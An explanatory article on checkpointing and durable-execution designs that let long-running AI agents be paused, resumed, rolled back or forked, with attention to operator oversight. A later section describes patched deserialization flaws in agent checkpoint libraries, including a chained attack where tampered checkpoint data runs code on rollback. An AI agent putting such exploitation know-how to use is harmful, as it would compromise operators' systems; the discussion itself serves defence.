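# Checkpointing and pause-and-resume architectures for long-running AI agents

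## What does it mean to pause an AI agent?

Checkpointing means saving a running program's state so that the program can stop and later continue from that point instead of starting over. Engineers have long used it to protect computations from crashes. They now also use it for AI agents, programs in which a language model works on a task, sometimes for hours or days, and chooses the steps itself. Checkpointing lets an agent recover from a machine failure or wait over a weekend for a signature. It also lets the operator, the person supervising the agent, stop it without losing its work. Engineers have measured in some detail how well checkpointing works, but there is much less evidence on whether it makes operators more willing to stop an agent that worries them.

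### The loop and the program around it

An agent is a language model run in a loop. According to the documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the company's Claude models, the model receives a prompt and a list of tools, then responds with text, tool calls, or both. A program runs the tools and returns the results to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model responds without calling a tool. Each model call, together with any tool calls it produces, is a turn. In Anthropic's example, a user wants failing tests fixed, which takes four turns. In the first, the model runs the tests, and three fail. It reads two files in the second turn, makes an edit and reruns the tests in the third, and reports that they all pass in the fourth.

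Companies define a turn differently. GitHub's *The agent loop*, on the Copilot command-line tool, treats a turn as one pass through the loop, with one model call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), on OpenAI's coding agent, defines a turn as everything from the user's message to the agent's final reply, which may include hundreds of tool calls. An operator who asks an agent to stop "after this turn" could wait a few minutes under GitHub's definition and several hours under OpenAI's.

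The harness is the ordinary program that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and keeps the record. It matters more than the model for pausing, because the model keeps nothing it needs from one call to the next. Codex, as Bolin explains, sends the whole conversation again with every request. (The provider caches some of the computation, but losing the cache only makes requests slower and more expensive.) Whatever has to survive a pause between turns is therefore in the harness or in the things the agent has acted on.

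Most of those things are in the sandbox, the isolated container or virtual machine where the agent's commands run. The harness can run inside the sandbox or send commands in from outside. *Crab* (Tianyuan Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on saving and restoring sandboxes, reports that both arrangements are common.

Suppose an agent is moving a firm's customer records to a new system. The job takes 120 turns of three minutes each, six hours in all. The agent edits files, keeps a test server running to check its work, and writes the records to a remote database. At turn 90, about four and a half hours in, it must get approval before paying a customer a refund. The number of turns is realistic. Tianyuan Wu and colleagues put the expected length of a task at 117 turns in their traces of command-line work, though the turns in those traces were much shorter, with a median of 3.34 seconds.

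### Five places where state lives

If the operator stops this agent at turn 90, someone who wants to carry on later needs to know, or still have, the following:

- the conversation: the instructions, every tool request so far and every result
- the position in the workflow: that turn 89 finished, that a refund is waiting for an answer, which permissions the agent already has
- the files the agent has edited or created
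- the running processes, here the test server and whatever it holds in memory
- the outside world: the rows already in the remote database and, later on, the refund.

The position in the workflow is the easiest of these to overlook because a good log of the conversation seems to imply it, but whether it does depends on the harness. *Business Arena* (2026), which tests agents that run a business in a simulated marketplace, reports that logs and files alone were not enough to recover the harness's state exactly. To continue runs from saved points, it stores the exact context and tool boundary for the next request. In the hosted service that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes, the harness writes each event to an outside log as it goes, so the position is never only in the harness's memory and a new harness can read the log and resume from the last event.

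### What a checkpoint covers

A checkpoint is a stored record of state from which a run can continue. None of the usual kinds of checkpoint covers all five places. *Safe to Resume?* (Guanlong Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve checkpointing systems for agents and sorts them by recovery boundary, the line between the state a checkpoint restores and the state it does not.

Their model is worth setting out, here in simpler notation, because it shows exactly what a restored run is made of. They treat the agent as a set of components $P_1, \dots, P_n$ (the conversation, the workspace, a tool's process and so on), each of which changes at its own pace. A checkpoint taken at time $c$ covers some subset $K$ of them. If the run returns to that checkpoint at a later time $r$, it continues from

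$$\big(S_K(c),\; R,\; W(r)\big)$$

Components inside $K$ return to $S_K(c)$, their states at time $c$. Components outside $K$ end up in some state $R$ that the checkpoint does not control. They may have kept running, for example, or restarted empty. The outside world $W$ stays as it is at the moment of return. These states may never have existed at the same time, and even a checkpoint of every component does not restore $W$.

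In practice the boundary falls at one of three levels. Framework checkpoints store what the agent software manages. LangGraph, a widely used framework that represents an agent's work as a graph of steps, saves the messages, intermediate results and pending steps after each round of steps. The Agent SDK's saved sessions are narrower still, and Anthropic warns that they save the conversation but not the filesystem.

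Workspace checkpoints also save the project's files. The coding agent Cline copies the whole workspace into a hidden Git repository after each file edit or terminal command, and lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers the same choice, but according to Anthropic's documentation it records only edits made through its own editing tools, not changes made by shell commands. If the record-moving agent renames a folder with a shell command, rewinding will not restore the old name. This gap is sizeable because shell commands made up 60.4% of all tool calls in the *Crab* traces, though many of them change nothing.

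A snapshot at the level of the operating system or virtual machine captures the sandbox's whole disk and, in the most complete versions, the memory of its running processes. E2B, which rents out sandboxes, provides snapshots of this kind. Customers can use them to start new sandboxes with the same programs already running.

| State | Framework | Workspace | Operating system or virtual machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
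| Conversation | yes | in part, or as an option | only if it is stored in the sandbox |
| Position in the workflow | yes | in part | only if it is stored in the sandbox |
| Files | no | project files, with gaps | yes |
| Running processes | no | no | yes, if the snapshot includes memory |
| Outside world | no | no | no |

Levels further right in the table aren't necessarily better, because they don't always save everything that the levels to their left save. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, even a perfect snapshot of the sandbox can miss the entire conversation. A complete pause therefore usually needs records of both the sandbox and the conversation, taken at the same moment.

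Designers can also limit what an agent leaves running, instead of expanding what a checkpoint saves. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training software agents, runs every tool call to completion and forbids background processes, so nothing the agent started is still running at the end of a turn. Saved files and the matching conversation are then enough to resume. Under these rules, the record-moving agent would have to give up its permanent test server and start a new one for each check.

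No such trick works for the last row. Distributed computing researchers faced this problem well before language models existed, and *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* defines the outside world as the input and output devices that cannot roll back. What counts as outside depends on who controls it. *Business Arena*'s marketplace is a database, so its builders can rewind the customers along with the agent. The firm could in principle rewind its new database too, if it took a copy at every checkpoint, but it could not rewind a payment that has reached a customer's bank.

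### Stopping, continuing and going back

Pausing a run stops it but keeps its state, while terminating it stops it for good, so any further work restarts at turn 1. Halting covers both. If the operator terminates the record-moving agent at turn 90, the firm loses about four and a half hours of work and still has a half-filled database to clean up, because termination doesn't undo what the agent has already done.

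Resuming continues a run from its latest saved state. Rolling back returns it to an earlier checkpoint. The operator might roll back from turn 90 to turn 60, discarding an hour and a half of work, if they think the trouble began after turn 60. Forking starts a separate continuation from a checkpoint and leaves the original run unchanged. The operator might fork at turn 60 to try another way of converting addresses. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the interface through which other programs drive Codex, has separate commands for cancelling work in progress, resuming, forking and rolling back.

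Each of these operations affects only state inside the recovery boundary. Forking an Agent SDK session copies the conversation but not the files, so two forks working in the same directory will edit the same files. The problem is more serious when payments are involved. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for the purchase, picks a supplier and authorizes payment. It then returns to the checkpoint to compare another supplier. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again, or continue with the second supplier even though payment to the first is already authorized.

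The laptop trouble comes from rollback. In a clean pause, the harness stops between turns, saves everything, and resumes from that point, so the agent repeats nothing. But the latest checkpoint is often older than the stop. If the sandbox crashes at turn 90 and the last checkpoint was at turn 85, resuming means rolling back five turns, while any records the agent wrote to the database in those turns remain there.

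### Lossless as a claim to test

Vendors and researchers tend to call good checkpointing transparent or lossless. The useful meaning of these terms is that the resumed run behaves as if it had never stopped, which people can check.

One way to check whether an agent has resumed correctly is to compare its states before and after the pause. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) requires that a recovered run begin in the state recorded at the last completed step, or in an equal state that the software derives from the stored log alone, and that no external effect, such as a payment, happen twice. Two states are equal if they match in everything the framework lets a caller inspect. This definition makes the test precise but leaves out the sandbox, so a framework could pass even if the test server had stopped running.

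Tianyuan Wu and colleagues took 50 command-line tasks that an agent had completed in a clean run, injected one failure at a random point in each, and compared ways of recovering. A live model finished 28% of the tasks when only the conversation was restored, and 34% when the files were restored too. Starting again from the beginning solved all of them but took 1.55 times as long at the median. The researchers also replayed the model's recorded answers, so that it could not notice and repair damage. In that test, restoring the conversation alone was enough for 6% of tasks, and restoring the files as well was enough for 48%. These results apply to crashes in work that relies heavily on the shell. An operator who pauses an agent for ten minutes and leaves its sandbox running loses none of that state. But if the sandbox is gone, a saved conversation alone is usually not enough to finish such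 tasks.

To test whether a resumed agent behaves "as if it had never stopped", the fair comparison is between many resumed runs and many uninterrupted ones, to see whether they finish as often and have the same effects on the world. A word-for-word match is too strict a test, because even two uninterrupted runs of the same task would differ. *ACRFence* (2026), a study of security problems in restored agents, reports experiments in which agents made different tool calls after a restore than they had made before it. A checkpoint also cannot make an agent behave as if no time had passed, since customers go on changing their addresses while the record-moving agent is paused.

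### From crashes to supervision

Little of this machinery was first built to control agents. Tianyuan Wu's team list five uses for agent checkpoints: recovering from faults, moving off cheap cloud machines that the provider may reclaim, branching during training, trying out actions speculatively, and letting the agent undo its own mistakes. They don't list pausing by a supervisor, although they do mention operators who restore a sandbox after a catastrophic action. Anthropic moved its session log out of the container because the whole session used to be lost when the container failed.

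The other motive was the need to wait. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders stock for a manufacturer, waiting two days for a manager to approve a price and then three weeks for the goods. It is risky to depend on one process staying alive that long. Durable execution addresses this by storing a program's progress as it runs, so that the program can continue even if the process dies. It often does this by replay, which means re-running the code against stored results. A run that can survive a crash can also pause at an interrupt, a point where it waits for a person or another system to answer. Restate, which sells durable-execution software, presents human approval as one more use of the same mechanism.

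The refund at turn 90 is an interrupt of this sort. The firm's developers decided in advance where the agent would stop, and the operator only has to answer. Supervision in the stronger sense starts when an operator sees something odd at turn 47, where nobody planned a stop, and has to decide whether to intervene. One reason to want the ability to intervene at an unplanned point is that an agent may carry on after its operator's intent has changed, which a July 2026 United Nations University publication on governing agent harnesses lists as a risk.

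At turn 47, the agent has been working for well over two hours. If operators can halt it only by terminating it, a false alarm wastes all of that time, whereas a truly lossless pause would take only the few minutes needed to check. Lossless pausing should make operators more willing to step in if they hold back for fear of losing work. But it wouldn't help with other possible reasons, as they may not be watching, may not know what to look for, or may trust the agent too much.

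## How do durable-execution frameworks resume a stopped program?

A running program's memory holds its variables and its place in the code, and both are lost when the process dies. Durable-execution frameworks restore them in three ways. Replay reruns the code against a log of what has already happened. Step checkpointing saves the program's main data at certain boundaries and restarts from the latest one. Continuation checkpointing saves the program's live position in the code. The choice affects how much work an agent repeats after a stop, and how careful its developers must be with calls that pay someone or write to a database.

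### Replay from an event history

Temporal, an open-source platform for durable execution, resumes a stopped program by replay. Its technology comes from Uber and is more than a decade old, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Temporal and Durable Execution for AI Agents* (2026), so it predates language-model agents.

In a Temporal application, processes called workers run the developer's code, and a separate server, the Temporal service, keeps a detailed log of each run called an event history. When the code needs something from outside, such as a model's response or a database write, it sends the service a command. A worker then makes the call, and the service logs that the call started and what it returned. Recorded calls like this are known as activities in Temporal and steps in Cloudflare. The service doesn't log ordinary calculations between these calls, because a worker can repeat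 them.

Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* describes how a program recovers from a crash. If a worker dies and stops reporting back, the service reschedules its work after 10 seconds by default. A worker then fetches the history and runs the code from the first line with the original input. Each time the code issues a command, the framework looks for a match in the history. If the history holds a result, the framework returns it to the code without making the call again. After the last logged event, the framework makes new calls as usual.

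Suppose the record-moving agent's harness runs on Temporal, with every model call and tool call recorded. Its worker dies in turn 80, almost four hours in, while a tool is writing 500 customer records to the remote database.

| What the history holds | What happens when the code runs again |
| --- | --- |
| The start of the run, with the task and settings | The code begins at its first line with the same input |
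| The model's responses in turns 1 to 79 | The framework returns each stored response and sends nothing to the model |
| The tool results in turns 1 to 79 | The framework returns each stored result and runs no command |
| The model's response in turn 80, requesting the database write | The framework returns it from the log |
| The database write, scheduled but with no result | The framework makes this call for real |

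Replay restores the whole conversation and the harness's place in turn 80, but nothing else. If turn 12 started the test server, the log still contains the message that the server started, but replay doesn't start it again or redo the file edits. So if the sandbox died along with the worker, the agent resumes with a conversation that refers to files that no longer exist.

Durable Functions, part of Microsoft's Azure cloud, has the same design and uses replay even when nothing has gone wrong. Microsoft's *Durable orchestrations* explains that the framework can remove a program from memory whenever it is waiting for a call, and reruns it from the top when the result arrives. In Microsoft's example, a program greets Tokyo, Seattle and London in turn, and the history shows four starts for three calls. Messages the program prints to its log can therefore appear repeatedly. Recovering from a crash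 uses the same procedure as resuming after a wait, which is reassuring for anyone who wants to pause an agent, because the procedure is used constantly.

### Why the second run has to match the first

Replay works only if the code is deterministic, meaning that it issues the same commands in the same order each time it runs on the same input. Temporal gives the example of a program that draws a random number up to 100, sleeps for four hours if the number is at least 50, and then produces a report. On the first run it draws 84, so the history records a timer. On replay it draws 14, skips the sleep and tries to produce the report where the history has a timer, so replay can't continue. By default, Temporal keeps retrying instead of failing the run, which gives developers a chance to fix the code.

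Replay can work for an agent even though a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, because only the code between the recorded calls has to be deterministic. If the harness called the model directly, without recording the response, a model that originally asked to rename a folder in turn 12 might ask on replay to list the folder's contents, and the history would have no such command. Recording the response prevents this mismatch and saves the firm from paying for 80 model calls twice.

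Reading the clock can break replay in a less obvious way. The harness might, for example, check the time before each turn and request a progress report once an hour has passed. When it first runs turn 5, only 12 minutes have passed, so it requests nothing. When it replays turn 5 after the crash, almost four hours have passed, so it requests a report, a command that isn't in the history. AWS, which also offers durable execution, tells developers to put clock readings, generated identifiers, random numbers, file reads and outside calls inside recorded steps. On replay, each step returns the value from its first successful completion.

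Cloudflare's framework looks up stored results by step name. According to Cloudflare's *Rules of Workflows*, if a developer includes the current time in a step's name, the name changes on the next run and the framework executes the step again. This may repeat a payment without raising an error, whereas a mismatch in Temporal stops the program.

### When the reply gets lost

The write in turn 80 was scheduled but has no result in the log. The worker may have died before the database received anything, or after the database stored all 500 records but before the worker could report that. Temporal's documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Committing to DB at the end of an activity and Activity Idempotency*, warns that a retry in the second case could charge a customer twice.

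No framework can use its own log to tell these cases apart. A retry may store 500 records twice, but without one they may be missing. Temporal retries by default, so in *What is idempotency?* it promises "at least once" execution. A call can also run twice without a crash. Temporal's *Activity Definition* explains that the service can't detect a worker crash and relies on a time limit for each call, so a slow call can get a second attempt while the first is still running.

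The usual remedy is to make the call idempotent, so that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The harness sends an idempotency key, a unique label, along with the 500 records. The database checks whether it already has the key. If it doesn't, it stores the records and the key in a single transaction, so that it can't end up with only one of them. If it does, it returns the earlier outcome and stores nothing. The key has to be different for each call but the same for every attempt at that call, so the harness can't generate a new random key for each attempt. Temporal suggests combining the run's identifier with the activity's, since both survive a crash.

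Some services don't accept such keys. For a subscription charge, Cloudflare advises checking whether the customer has already paid before charging them. That is enough for most crashes, but two simultaneous attempts could both find no payment and charge the customer twice.

Keys protect against a repeated request, but not against the model making the decision again and choosing differently. After replay, the second attempt at turn 80 contains the same 500 records as the first because the model's response comes from the log. If the harness had to ask the model again, the model might divide the customers into different batches, and the old keys would no longer match any batch. *ACRFence*'s experiments, in which restored agents made different tool calls from before, suggest this could happen. The risk matters most for designs that save less often.

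### Restarting from the last boundary

Step checkpointing doesn't need a full history. In LangGraph, each step is a function called a node. LangGraph saves a checkpoint after each superstep, a round that runs every node that is due, in parallel if there are several. After a crash, it loads the latest checkpoint and continues from there. *Durable execution*, by LangGraph's maker LangChain, cautions that the code resumes at the start of the interrupted node, not at the line where it stopped.

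That could be good enough for the crash in turn 80. If the harness has separate nodes for the model call and the tools, the model's response is already saved and only the tool node runs again. But if that node makes three separate database writes and the crash comes after the second, the restarted node repeats the first two before making the third. Developers can prevent this by wrapping each write in a LangGraph task, whose result LangGraph stores separately. This is replay within a single node, so the code again has to be deterministic, and LangChain recommends idempotency keys here too.

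How much work a crash loses also depends on when LangGraph saves its checkpoints. In "exit" mode, it saves only when the run finishes, fails or pauses for a person, so a sudden crash loses everything since the run last started. "Async" mode saves while the next step is running, with a small risk that a crash loses the latest checkpoint. In the Python version, "sync" mode finishes each save before starting the next step. According to LangChain's documentation, "sync" mode in the JavaScript version can start later steps before a save completes, so a crash can still lose recent checkpoints.

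Inspect, a framework for testing AI models, saves less often. By default, it saves one checkpoint per 500,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), according to *Agent Checkpointing* from the UK's AI Security Institute. Users can set the interval in turns or minutes instead. Inspect waits for the current turn to end before saving, so a ten-minute tool call can delay a checkpoint by up to ten minutes. It then saves the conversation, the record of events and selected folders from the sandbox. A checkpoint is valid only once a small final file is in place, so a crash during saving leaves the previous checkpoint usable. On a retry, Inspect copies the saved folders into a new sandbox, but it doesn't restore programs that were running in the old one.

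METR, an organization that evaluates what AI agents can do, runs Inspect through its own system, Hawk. According to METR's *Checkpointing & resume*, checkpointing is off by default and runs every ten minutes once turned on. Hawk saves no sandbox files unless the task or the user specifies which folders to save.

If each turn takes three minutes, a ten-minute checkpoint interval becomes twelve minutes, because each checkpoint waits for a turn to end. The last checkpoint before the crash in turn 80 would come at the end of turn 76. The record-moving agent would lose three finished turns and part of a fourth, so its conversation would no longer include the records it had just written to the remote database. An evaluation run entirely inside a sandbox doesn't have this problem, so METR can reasonably accept a coarser design than the firm should.

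### Saving the position itself

Both replay and step checkpointing run some code a second time. To avoid this, Omar Abdelrahman, who is building a product called Trigora, proposes saving the program's continuation, which is the control state it needs to carry on from its current position (*Durable execution without history replay*, 2026). A compiler prepares the program so that the runtime can capture this state at each durable boundary. After a crash, the runtime loads the state and continues without needing the history. Code before the saved point can't take a different branch because it never runs again.

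Abdelrahman compared a prototype with Temporal on programs that had passed between 10 and 1,000 durable boundaries. Temporal's replay took about 61 milliseconds after 10 boundaries and 1.7 seconds after 1,000, while the prototype took between 0.6 and 0.9 milliseconds throughout. The test excluded worker creation time, and the live state was only about 4 KB.

That ratio is large, but it probably matters little for the record-moving agent. At turn 80 the agent has made about 160 recorded calls, so on these figures replay would take less than two seconds, in a job where each turn takes three minutes. An agent's live state also grows with every turn, because its harness needs the conversation so far to make the next model call. Abdelrahman acknowledges that recovery slows as the live state grows, and lists larger states, portable formats and changes of program version among the problems still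 to solve. The approach looks more promising for programs that make thousands of calls and keep little data from them.

### Waiting without a running process

At turn 90 the agent needs approval for a refund, and the approver may be away until Monday. A durable-execution framework stores what the run is waiting for and removes the program from memory. When the approval arrives, the framework starts a new process, replays the code up to the wait and returns the approval as the result of the wait.

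Cloudflare Workflows, a hosted service, works this way. Cloudflare's *Build a Durable AI Agent* makes each model call and each tool call a separate step, and lets the agent wait hours or days for a person's answer. The service may hibernate an idle run, which erases everything in the run's memory. In Cloudflare's example, a program collects pictures in an ordinary list and then sleeps for three hours. When it wakes, the list is empty, even though the results of the steps that filled it are in storage. Developers have to build such lists from the stored results.

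A single sleep can last 365 days, according to Cloudflare's *Limits*. Cloudflare caps a paying customer at 50,000 runs at a time but doesn't count waiting runs, so millions can wait at once. If the answer a run is waiting for arrives while the account is at its cap, the run joins a queue, so an operator who paused many agents might not get them all back immediately.

A waiting run uses no processor time but does take up storage, which Cloudflare's *Pricing* lists at 20 cents per gigabyte per month. One run can store at most a gigabyte on the paid plan, so storage for a month's wait costs at most 20 cents. A wait also counts as a step under Cloudflare's *Workflows pricing adds per-step billing* (2026), which set August 10, 2026 as the earliest date for charging for steps and storage. Steps beyond the monthly allowance cost 80 cents per 100,000, so a single wait adds very little to the bill.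 Similarly, an answer in the forum thread *Question about Workflow.await and Workflow.sleep* explains that a blocked Temporal program takes up database space and, until another program needs the room, a thread on the worker that keeps it cached.

These figures cover the harness but not the sandbox. A sandbox left running all weekend with a test server in it keeps using computing power, whatever the harness does. *Introducing Temporal and agentic sandboxes* (Ruhe and Steving, 2026) describes a demonstration that handles both. It runs an OpenAI Agents SDK agent as a Temporal program and keeps a snapshot of the sandbox's workspace, so an idle agent needs no live sandbox.

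### Is a checkpoint library enough?

LangChain tells developers that they already have durable execution if they use LangGraph with a checkpointer. Van Dongen disagrees in *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency*. Restate, which published the piece, has an interest in the answer because it sells a durable-execution runtime as the alternative, but the technical points can still be judged on their merits.

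A checkpoint library runs inside the agent's process, so it stops when that process crashes. The saved state may survive in a database, but something else has to detect that a run was interrupted, find its identifier and start it again. Developers often have to build that part themselves.

Restarting a stopped program risks putting two workers on the same job, because a process presumed dead may wake up and keep writing while its replacement runs. Restate numbers each attempt, and its log rejects entries from older attempts. Van Dongen also worries about software updates during long waits, such as when a fraud-checking tool that scores payments from 0 to 10 is replaced by a version that scores them from 0 to 100. An agent that received a 10 before the update and resumed after it would read an alarming score as a safe one. To avoid this, Restate keeps each run on the code version it started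 with.

The simpler designs can address some of the other complaints. Van Dongen describes a tool that makes three calls and repeats all of them after a crash. LangGraph's tasks prevent this if developers remember to use them. In another example, one of ten research agents working in parallel fails. LangGraph stores each node's output when the node finishes, so the successful agents don't have to run again.

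METR relies on a person to notice that an evaluation has crashed and type a command to resume it. Hawk first checks the status of the old job, and won't resume the evaluation if that job is still running or its status can't be determined. This prevents most double runs, but the evaluation stays stopped until someone notices the crash. UK AISI lets an evaluation continue by default even when a checkpoint fails to save, because it treats durability as "a nicety, not a correctness requirement." That seems right for tests that can be run again.

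Developers who want recorded steps don't necessarily need a separate runtime either. DBOS's *Durable Execution for Building Crashproof AI Agents* presents a library that keeps them in an ordinary Postgres database. Its example is an agent that emails a manager about any refund above $1,000 and waits, for days if necessary. The program picks up its pending refunds when it restarts after a crash. (DBOS is a vendor too, and something still has to restart the program.)

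Van Dongen is right that a checkpoint library alone isn't enough for an agent like the record-moving one, which runs unattended and changes things outside its sandbox. But a full runtime doesn't fully solve the problem either. Temporal also infers a crash from a lack of response, so it can mistake a slow worker for a crashed one. Rejecting the old worker's log entries keeps the log consistent but can't retract a payment request the worker has already sent, so the firm needs idempotency keys whichever product it buys.

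### Who runs agents this way

The clearest account from a user comes from Cursor, which makes a coding agent. In *What we’ve learned building cloud agents*, Ma recalls that Cursor's servers first picked up agents and ran them to completion, and that the early beta often achieved only "one 9" of reliability, or about 90%. Cursor was rebuilding much of what Temporal already offered, so it moved to Temporal. Ma credits that move alone with raising reliability above two nines, or 99%. Temporal now handles more than 50 million actions a day for Cursor, across more than 7 million workflows, and some runs last for days or weeks. This is good evidence that durable execution works at scale for agents, but it doesn't show how durable execution compares with LangGraph, because Cursor's old system wasn't a checkpoint library.

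Cursor used to give each agent an "eternal" workflow. It now uses several shorter ones that end after a single task, which makes it easier to upgrade the code. It keeps the agent's loop, the machine and the conversation separate so it can replace a machine without ending the run.

Anthropic built its own system for Managed Agents. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the session log as a record of every model call, tool call and result, much like Temporal's history. If a sandbox fails, the harness reports this to Claude as a failed tool call, and Claude decides whether to try again in a new sandbox. Temporal would make that decision with a fixed retry rule. If the failed command was a payment, Claude would have to find out whether the payment went through.

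OpenAI's repository includes the Temporal demonstration, which Temporal's staff built with OpenAI's engineers. The demonstration shows that the two products work together, but not how many customers use both. Adoption is uneven even among specialists. METR says most of the agents it runs don't yet support checkpointing, and *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* still called durable execution "an emerging pattern" in November 2026.

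## What goes into a saved state, and what cannot be written down?

A running program keeps its data as objects that refer to one another by memory address, and those addresses mean nothing to another process. Serialization converts the objects into a sequence of bytes that a program can store or send, and deserialization rebuilds them. Here is what the record-moving agent's harness might write at turn 90, while a $45 refund waits for approval:

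```json
{
  "schema_version": 3,
  "model": "model-a",
  "messages": {"count": 180, "file": "conversation.jsonl", "sha256": "9f2c..."},
  "position": {"turn": 90, "boundary": "after_model"},
  "pending_call": {
    "id": "run7-turn90",
    "tool": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {"customer": 20714, "amount": 45},
    "status": "awaiting_approval"
  },
  "permissions": ["edit_workspace", "write_records"],
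  "budget": {"limit_usd": 60, "used_usd": 41},
  "workspace": {"archive": "workspace-90.tar", "sha256": "c41a..."}
}
```

The 180 messages are the original instructions, a model response and a tool result for each of the 89 finished turns, and the response containing the refund request. The messages are in a separate file, and the agent's working files are also stored outside the state, so the state contains only pointers to them. A pointer is useless if the file has since changed, so the harness also stores each file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes with the contents.

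*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) tests this arrangement by moving a paused task from a laptop to a desktop. On the laptop, a model tidied four records. The experiment's software saved the result, a relative path to it, its hash and the number of the next stage, then exported the task. The desktop checked the files, resumed the task and got the right totals on its first attempt. The laptop would not restart its own copy, so the task could not run in two places. This was a small test, with two stages, no tool calls, and the same model on both machines.

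Frameworks don't all keep these fields together. A checkpoint in Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit, contains only a position, a turn number and a schema version. The position shows whether the agent stopped before or after running the model's tool calls. A separate session manager stores the conversation, so a developer who saves only the checkpoint won't have it. Microsoft's Agent Framework saves much more, including pending messages and unanswered requests, but it saves a component's own data only if the developer has written a method to do so.

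### What disappears with the process

Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* has an unusually clear list of what is lost. The platform can remove an idle agent from memory after about 70 to 140 seconds, and a crash or software update can remove it at any time. Database tables, scheduled tasks and explicitly saved state survive. Ordinary variables, running timers, open network requests and closures do not. (A closure is a function bundled with the variables it was using when the program created it.) Developers can save a substitute for each:

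| What the process loses | Why it is lost | What to save instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary variable | Nothing saves it automatically | A field in the saved state |
| Running timer | The countdown exists only inside the process | A date, a time and the name of a function to call |
| Open network request | The server at the other end holds half of the connection | The request and its idempotency key |
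| Closure | It refers to code and variables in this process's memory | The function's name and its inputs |

Cloudflare's scheduled tasks survive because they are stored as database rows, which the platform reads when it is time to wake the agent. For work in progress, Cloudflare provides "fibers". The platform writes a row when the work starts, and the developer's code adds notes to it at chosen points, such as "prepared" once it has gathered what it needs. If the process dies, the platform later passes the latest note to a recovery function, where the developer's code determines how to continue. A snapshot of the process's entire memory would preserve some of this state directly, but not the other end of a network connection.

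A credential such as a database password is easy to save, but anyone who can read the checkpoint can then use it, and a temporary credential may expire before the agent resumes. Check Point, a security company, advises developers to keep secrets out of prompts, logs and agent state. The harness can instead save the credential's name and fetch the current credential when it resumes.

Saved permissions can also go out of date. The state above gives the agent permission to write records, but the firm might withdraw that permission on Saturday. A harness that restores the saved list without checking it would give that permission back. When the agent runtime described in *Agent libOS* (2026) forks a run, it checks the saved permissions against the current ones and removes any that have been revoked or have expired. It also discards actions the model had requested but not yet taken, so a fork at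 turn 90 would not issue the refund a second time.

### State the model provider holds

Some of an agent's state is on the model provider's computers or in a form only the provider can read. Many models reason before they answer, but the provider doesn't release the raw text. This hidden reasoning is harder to replace than cached computation. Anthropic returns "thinking blocks" whose readable text is either a summary or empty. Google's *Thought signatures* describes encrypted versions of the model's reasoning, which developers must send back exactly as they received them. With Gemini 3 models, requests fail if they omit these signatures during tool use. A harness can therefore store the reasoning, but its developers can't read it, edit it or convert it for another provider's model.

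According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a block from the newest Claude models also works only if the instructions, the tool definitions and every earlier message are unchanged. Otherwise, depending on a setting, the request may fail or the model may answer without the affected reasoning. Blocks from some models are also limited to the account that produced them or one linked to it. Suppose the firm removes a customer's address from turn 10 of the saved conversation over the weekend. Anthropic tells developers to delete every thinking block after that point too, so on Monday the agent would resume without most of its earlier reasoning.

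Hosted sandboxes can disappear while an agent is paused. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* runs a model's Python code in a container that expires after 20 minutes without use, and a human approval could easily take longer than that. OpenAI then discards the container's files and everything in its memory, and they can't be recovered. A user in the forum thread *"Container is expired" error in OpenAI Responses API Stream* found that a stored conversation wouldn't continue after its container had expired. The user worked around this by deleting the record of the tool call from the conversation, which leaves the agent with no record of running that code. OpenAI recommends that developers keep all related data on their own systems.

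### Loading a checkpoint can run code

The state at turn 90 is in JSON, a text format for numbers, strings, lists and named fields. People can read it, and so can programs in any common language. JSON has no standard way to represent dates or custom object types, so developers have to convert these themselves. Python's own format, pickle, handles most Python objects by storing instructions for rebuilding them, including which functions to call. But anyone who can alter a pickle file can make the program that loads it run code of their choice.

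Microsoft's framework uses pickle for the parts of a checkpoint that JSON can't represent. By default, it rebuilds only its own types and a built-in list of safe ones, and loading fails if the checkpoint contains any other type. Developers can add types to the list. Microsoft still warns them never to load a checkpoint that someone may have tampered with.

JSON is safer only while a program treats it as plain data. LangGraph extends both JSON and msgpack, the compact binary format it uses by default, so that checkpoints can describe Python objects, and both extensions have had security flaws. LangGraph fell back on its JSON mode when msgpack failed. An attacker who got malicious data saved in that mode could run code when the program loaded it, according to *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Version 3.0 of the checkpoint library fixes this by no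 longer rebuilding custom objects saved in JSON mode, according to Docker's *CVE-2025-64439*. The msgpack mode had a similar flaw, listed in OSV's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026), which LangGraph 1.0.10 fixes. Version 4.1.1 of the checkpoint library fixes another flaw in JSON loading, listed in GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026).

Both of the 2026 flaws require an attacker to be able to alter stored checkpoints. GitLab's advisory reports no known use of the June flaw and gives this requirement as a reason not to be alarmed, since in most deployments such access already implies a serious incident. That reasoning is fair for a single flaw, but Check Point showed how two can be combined. A weakness in LangGraph's search of its SQLite checkpoint database let an attacker control what data the search returned. LangGraph then loaded that data, triggering the msgpack flaw. The attack worked only on self-hosted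 systems that let users supply the search filter. Patches are available for both flaws.

One of the same researchers told the Nexus Podcast that they had also found problems in other agent frameworks, including Microsoft's. *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework* (Callahan, 2026) gives a secondhand account of the Microsoft flaw, since patched, which let one user plant malicious data in a checkpoint that would run when another user rewound their session. If that account is right, an operator could have triggered the attack by rolling back a misbehaving agent.

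### When the software changes during the pause

The firm's developers may update the harness while the agent waits. If the new version uses amounts in cents, it would read the saved 45 as 45 cents and underpay the customer by $44.55. The `schema_version` field is there to prevent this. The new code is written for version 4, so when it finds version 3, it can either reject the state or migrate it by running a function that converts the old format to the new one. Here the function would multiply the amount by 100.

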